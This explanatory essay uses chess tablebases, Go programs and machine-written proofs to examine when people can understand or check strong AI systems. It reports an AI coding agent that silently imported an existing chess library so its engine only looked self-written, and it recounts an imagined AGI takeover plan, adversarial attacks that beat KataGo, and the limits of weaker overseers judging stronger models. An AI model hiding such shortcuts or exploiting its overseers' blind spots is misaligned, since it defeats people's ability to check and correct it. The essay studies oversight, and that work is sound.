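
In *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, King (2023) expected that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks) overpowered humanity, its plan would look stupid rather than brilliant. He based this on chess computers, which he wrote value the pieces much as eighteenth-century players did and found no new openings, yet beat everyone with ugly moves. His invented example of such a plan starts with phone calls offering free mayonnaise and ends with the people it recruits breaking into an armoury.

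A commenter called p.b. replied that old engines played ugly moves because of their limitations, and won because they calculated better than people. AlphaZero's games are beautiful, and p.b. expected play to become more elegant as it approaches perfection.

Others brought up speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible, which often look senseless to ordinary players. One reply pointed out that speedrunners usually need many attempts on an exact copy of the game to develop their tricks. A plan that has to work without rehearsal might look more conventional.

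Another commenter in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* held that tablebases are a better guide than AlphaZero's games. The commenter relied on Griffiths's argument that subgoals are necessary only because computation is limited, and predicted strategies that would not necessarily look stupid but that nobody could divide into parts small enough to hold in mind. The commenter also quoted Krabbé, who found the 262-move mate "like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian".

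Some evidence supports p.b.'s description of AlphaZero. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post about narrow and general AI, says experts can understand most of AlphaZero's moves and that exceptions are rare. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same case to argue that a superhuman system is not omnipotent. Its striking example, though, comes from a linked ChessBase article, and a footnote acknowledges that the example is from tablebases, not AlphaZero.

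Go experts had more trouble with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to a report quoted in Wei's *Chasm of comprehension*, even the world's best players could not understand some of the moves AlphaGo made against a copy of itself.

Tablebases also contain wins that any club player can explain, so they don't settle the debate in favour of incomprehensible strategies. How much of perfect play people can follow depends on the problem.

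### Exhaustive search or intelligence

A second LessWrong discussion, *davidmanheim's shortform*, was about whether some achievements are beyond human understanding. David Manheim suggested that chess is reassuring, because people can watch AlphaZero's games and mostly see what it is doing. The writer Gwern replied that endgame databases are "just plain inscrutable". In his view, the whole tree of possible play determines the moves, and there is probably no smaller explanation for anyone to find, however intelligent. He compared looking for one to asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

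Gwern may be right about some endgames, but nobody has shown that the long wins lack a short method. Another participant suggested that today's AI may be too weak to write a good textbook on them.

Manheim answered that tablebases come from exhaustive search, which is different from intelligence. He contrasted them with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which surprised experts and was found without checking every possibility. If strange and powerful solutions elsewhere resemble move 37, an AI could find ones that people cannot understand. But if they resemble endgame wins, even a very capable AI would need exhaustive search to find them, and there would be too many possibilities to check.

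A rough count supports him. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions. A situation described by only 50 yes-or-no facts has 2^50 possible states, or about 1,126 trillion. Most practical problems need far more than 50 facts, so retrograde analysis will not solve the problems of running a company or a city.

This is a good objection to using tablebases to predict what AI systems will do. It does not affect the argument about purpose, because one example is enough to support that argument, however the strategy came about.

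### When the rules are incomplete

The program that builds a tablebase has a complete list of legal moves, but Gwern pointed out that outside the abstract game, chess exists only in particular versions, such as a piece of software with bugs. A player that could exploit a bug might win before its opponent moved a pawn.

If the list of possible actions is incomplete, a proof covers only the actions on the list. The record wins in chess are a mild example, since they hold only without the fifty-move rule.

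An AI system that plans for the real world has to rely on a model of how people and equipment behave. A plan proven to succeed in the model could still fail because of something the model left out. An engineer who could not understand the plan would also have trouble noticing which of the model's assumptions it depended on.

### When the goal is hard to check

Anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a final position is checkmate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects surprising strategies from other games, where success is similarly clear. Libratus, a poker program, made unusually large bets, and a program for the board game Diplomacy completely abandoned its home territory. The paper credits such discoveries to powerful optimisation of well-specified goals, but adds that these successes can distract from the harder problem of making a program's objective match what people intend.

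*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes a study in which AI coding agents wrote chess engines in many programming languages. One engine was styled with CSS, a language for the appearance of web pages. Its early drafts silently imported an existing chess library, which did the chess work.

Playing games against this engine would not have exposed the problem, because a program that uses someone else's chess code can still play good moves. The researchers wanted the agent to write the chess part itself, which they could check only by looking at the code. They read the changes to each engine, searched for imported chess libraries, and made sure that the program they tested each engine against was independent of it.

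A checkmate found by looking up moves in a tablebase is still a checkmate. The coding task, however, also had a requirement about how the program reached its result, so a good result was not enough.

### When some replies are missing

A tablebase number assumes the opponent's best defence. A learned program's record is closer to an average over the opponents it has played, so the record can be excellent even if the program loses badly to a kind of opponent it has rarely faced.

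This has happened in Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Researchers trained another program specifically to beat it, and that program won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the program that defeated KataGo. It won by steering KataGo into positions that people judge correctly but KataGo misjudges.

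Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the losing positions to its training. The program then defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81 percent of games at a search setting well above the superhuman level. Training this attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
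- They trained a program with a different type of network. It lost to attacks of the same general kind.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never learn to handle positions those opponents avoid. The repaired programs beat nearly all the attackers they had trained against, but none withstood a new attacker.

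The newest network tested was from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may do better. The problem remains open for AI systems in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) calls training against attacks "a standard but flawed defense", but also notes that developers have made their models much more laborious to attack.

Chess engines also have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish overrates extra material that can never lead to a win, even though beginners can see that it can't. Leela does no better. The post does not conclude that such systems are harmless, since Stockfish still beats every human player and an AI with similar gaps could still be dangerous.

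So an observer cannot assume that a strange move by a strong learned program is sound because the program is strong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some machine-written mathematics has a guarantee much like a tablebase's. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so a reader can be confident that a theorem follows from its assumptions without understanding why. People check tablebases for the same purpose.

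OpenAI's 2026 releases differed in how much of the work had this guarantee. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the proofs contains "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean.

The October release was much larger and less complete. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to rely on the written arguments, some of which OpenAI warned could contain errors.

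OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A complete Lean proof cannot contain a mistake like the wrong sign.

Human checking is slow at this scale. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them notable, and that only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

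Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If someone typed it into Lean and left out the word "prime", Lean would accept a one-line proof of a trivial fact. A tablebase program could likewise contain a wrong rule, but the rules of chess are short and every player knows them.

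OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, shows another gap between checking an answer and explaining it, because the proof that people can read may not be the one that Lean, a proof-checking program, checked. The company said the model found the solution in 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

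On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders cannot use Lean to check the proof until they have it.

Some of the October papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

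This is weaker evidence of opacity than Krabbé's. A badly written proof may become clear when someone rewrites it, but the 549-move mate was already in a notation Krabbé reads fluently. Rewriting seems possible in some cases. The start-up Axiom Math told Axios that five leading journals had accepted Lean-checked proofs from its system, each with an article written by people (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026)).

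### Judging a stronger system

Most AI output is not verified by a tablebase or a Lean proof, so a person or another model has to judge it, and that judge is often weaker at the task than the system that produced the output.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models this as a contest in which the overseer and the stronger system have Elo ratings, like chess players. An overseer may do better by supervising a slightly stronger model, which supervises a stronger one in turn, but every step has to succeed. The standard Elo formula gives a simplified version of the trade-off. An overseer that is d points behind succeeds with probability

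1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Suppose the system is 400 points stronger, but the task favours the overseer by 300 points. Direct oversight leaves the overseer 100 points behind, with a 36 percent chance of success. With one model halfway between them, each step covers 200 points, so the overseer is 100 points ahead both times. Each step succeeds 64 percent of the time, and both succeed 41 percent of the time. Using four steps of 100 points lowers the chance of success to 33 percent, because there are more chances to fail. If the gap is 800 points, four steps work best, but they all succeed only about 17 percent of the time.

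When the task favours the stronger system instead, the paper finds that a single step appears best. Its experiments used four games: the party game Mafia, debate, hiding a backdoor in code, and a simulated war. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at the same rating gap, and in all four games that chance fell as the other system became stronger.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps a weaker model score a stronger model's answers. Developers can use such scores in training. In the tests, the weaker model sees the answer alone, an argument from a single adviser, or a debate with opposing arguments.

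Solved endgames would suit such experiments well because the tablebase gives the correct result, which the judge doesn't know. Two engines could argue over which of two moves wins. In king and pawn against king, the engine with the right move could show the judge a refutation a few moves long. In KRNKNN, the refutation might take two hundred moves. A judge who could not see progress in those moves would have little reason to believe it, so debate would fail in the positions where the judge most needs help.

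The evidence from chess is about explaining moves, not scoring them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) asked eight language models why an engine prefers one move to another. A good answer names something that becomes true after the preferred move but not after the other. The models often cited surface features of the position instead of ideas a player could use again. A judge who relied on such explanations could feel well informed and still be unable to tell a good move from a bad one.

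Models seem to judge better than this in mathematics. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, had experts grade more than 5,000 proofs that AI models had written for competition problems, and found that language models come close to human experts at deciding whether such a proof is correct. Competition problems have known solutions, though, so a judge can compare an unfamiliar proof with one of them.

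Research problems are harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten problems set by specialists. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably correct. It had also been confident about another until experts found an error in it, and several were still under review (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

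### What an observer can infer

The chess case shows that an AI system's actions can have a point even when an observer cannot see it. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to be purposeful or aimless, then cannot see the point of its actions. If this happens 30 percent of the time with purposeful systems and 90 percent of the time with aimless ones, the chance that this system is purposeful falls to 25 percent. If it happens 90 percent of the time with both, the chance stays at 50 percent, because the observation is not evidence either way.

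Tablebases show that purposeful systems can make moves experts cannot explain, but they do not show how often purposeful AI systems in general act in ways experts cannot explain. Without other evidence of how often this happens, an observer has no grounds for treating unexplained behavior as a sign of aimlessness. Leela's wandering king in its rook ending shows that such behavior is not a sign of hidden brilliance either.

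Success is also easy to misread, because the same moves can serve different goals, as in the first 205 moves of the KRNKNN win. The chess engine with the borrowed library would have satisfied anyone who looked only at its games. To find out whether a system pursues the intended goal, people have to test it in situations where that goal and its likely substitutes require different actions. A long run of successes may not include any such situation.
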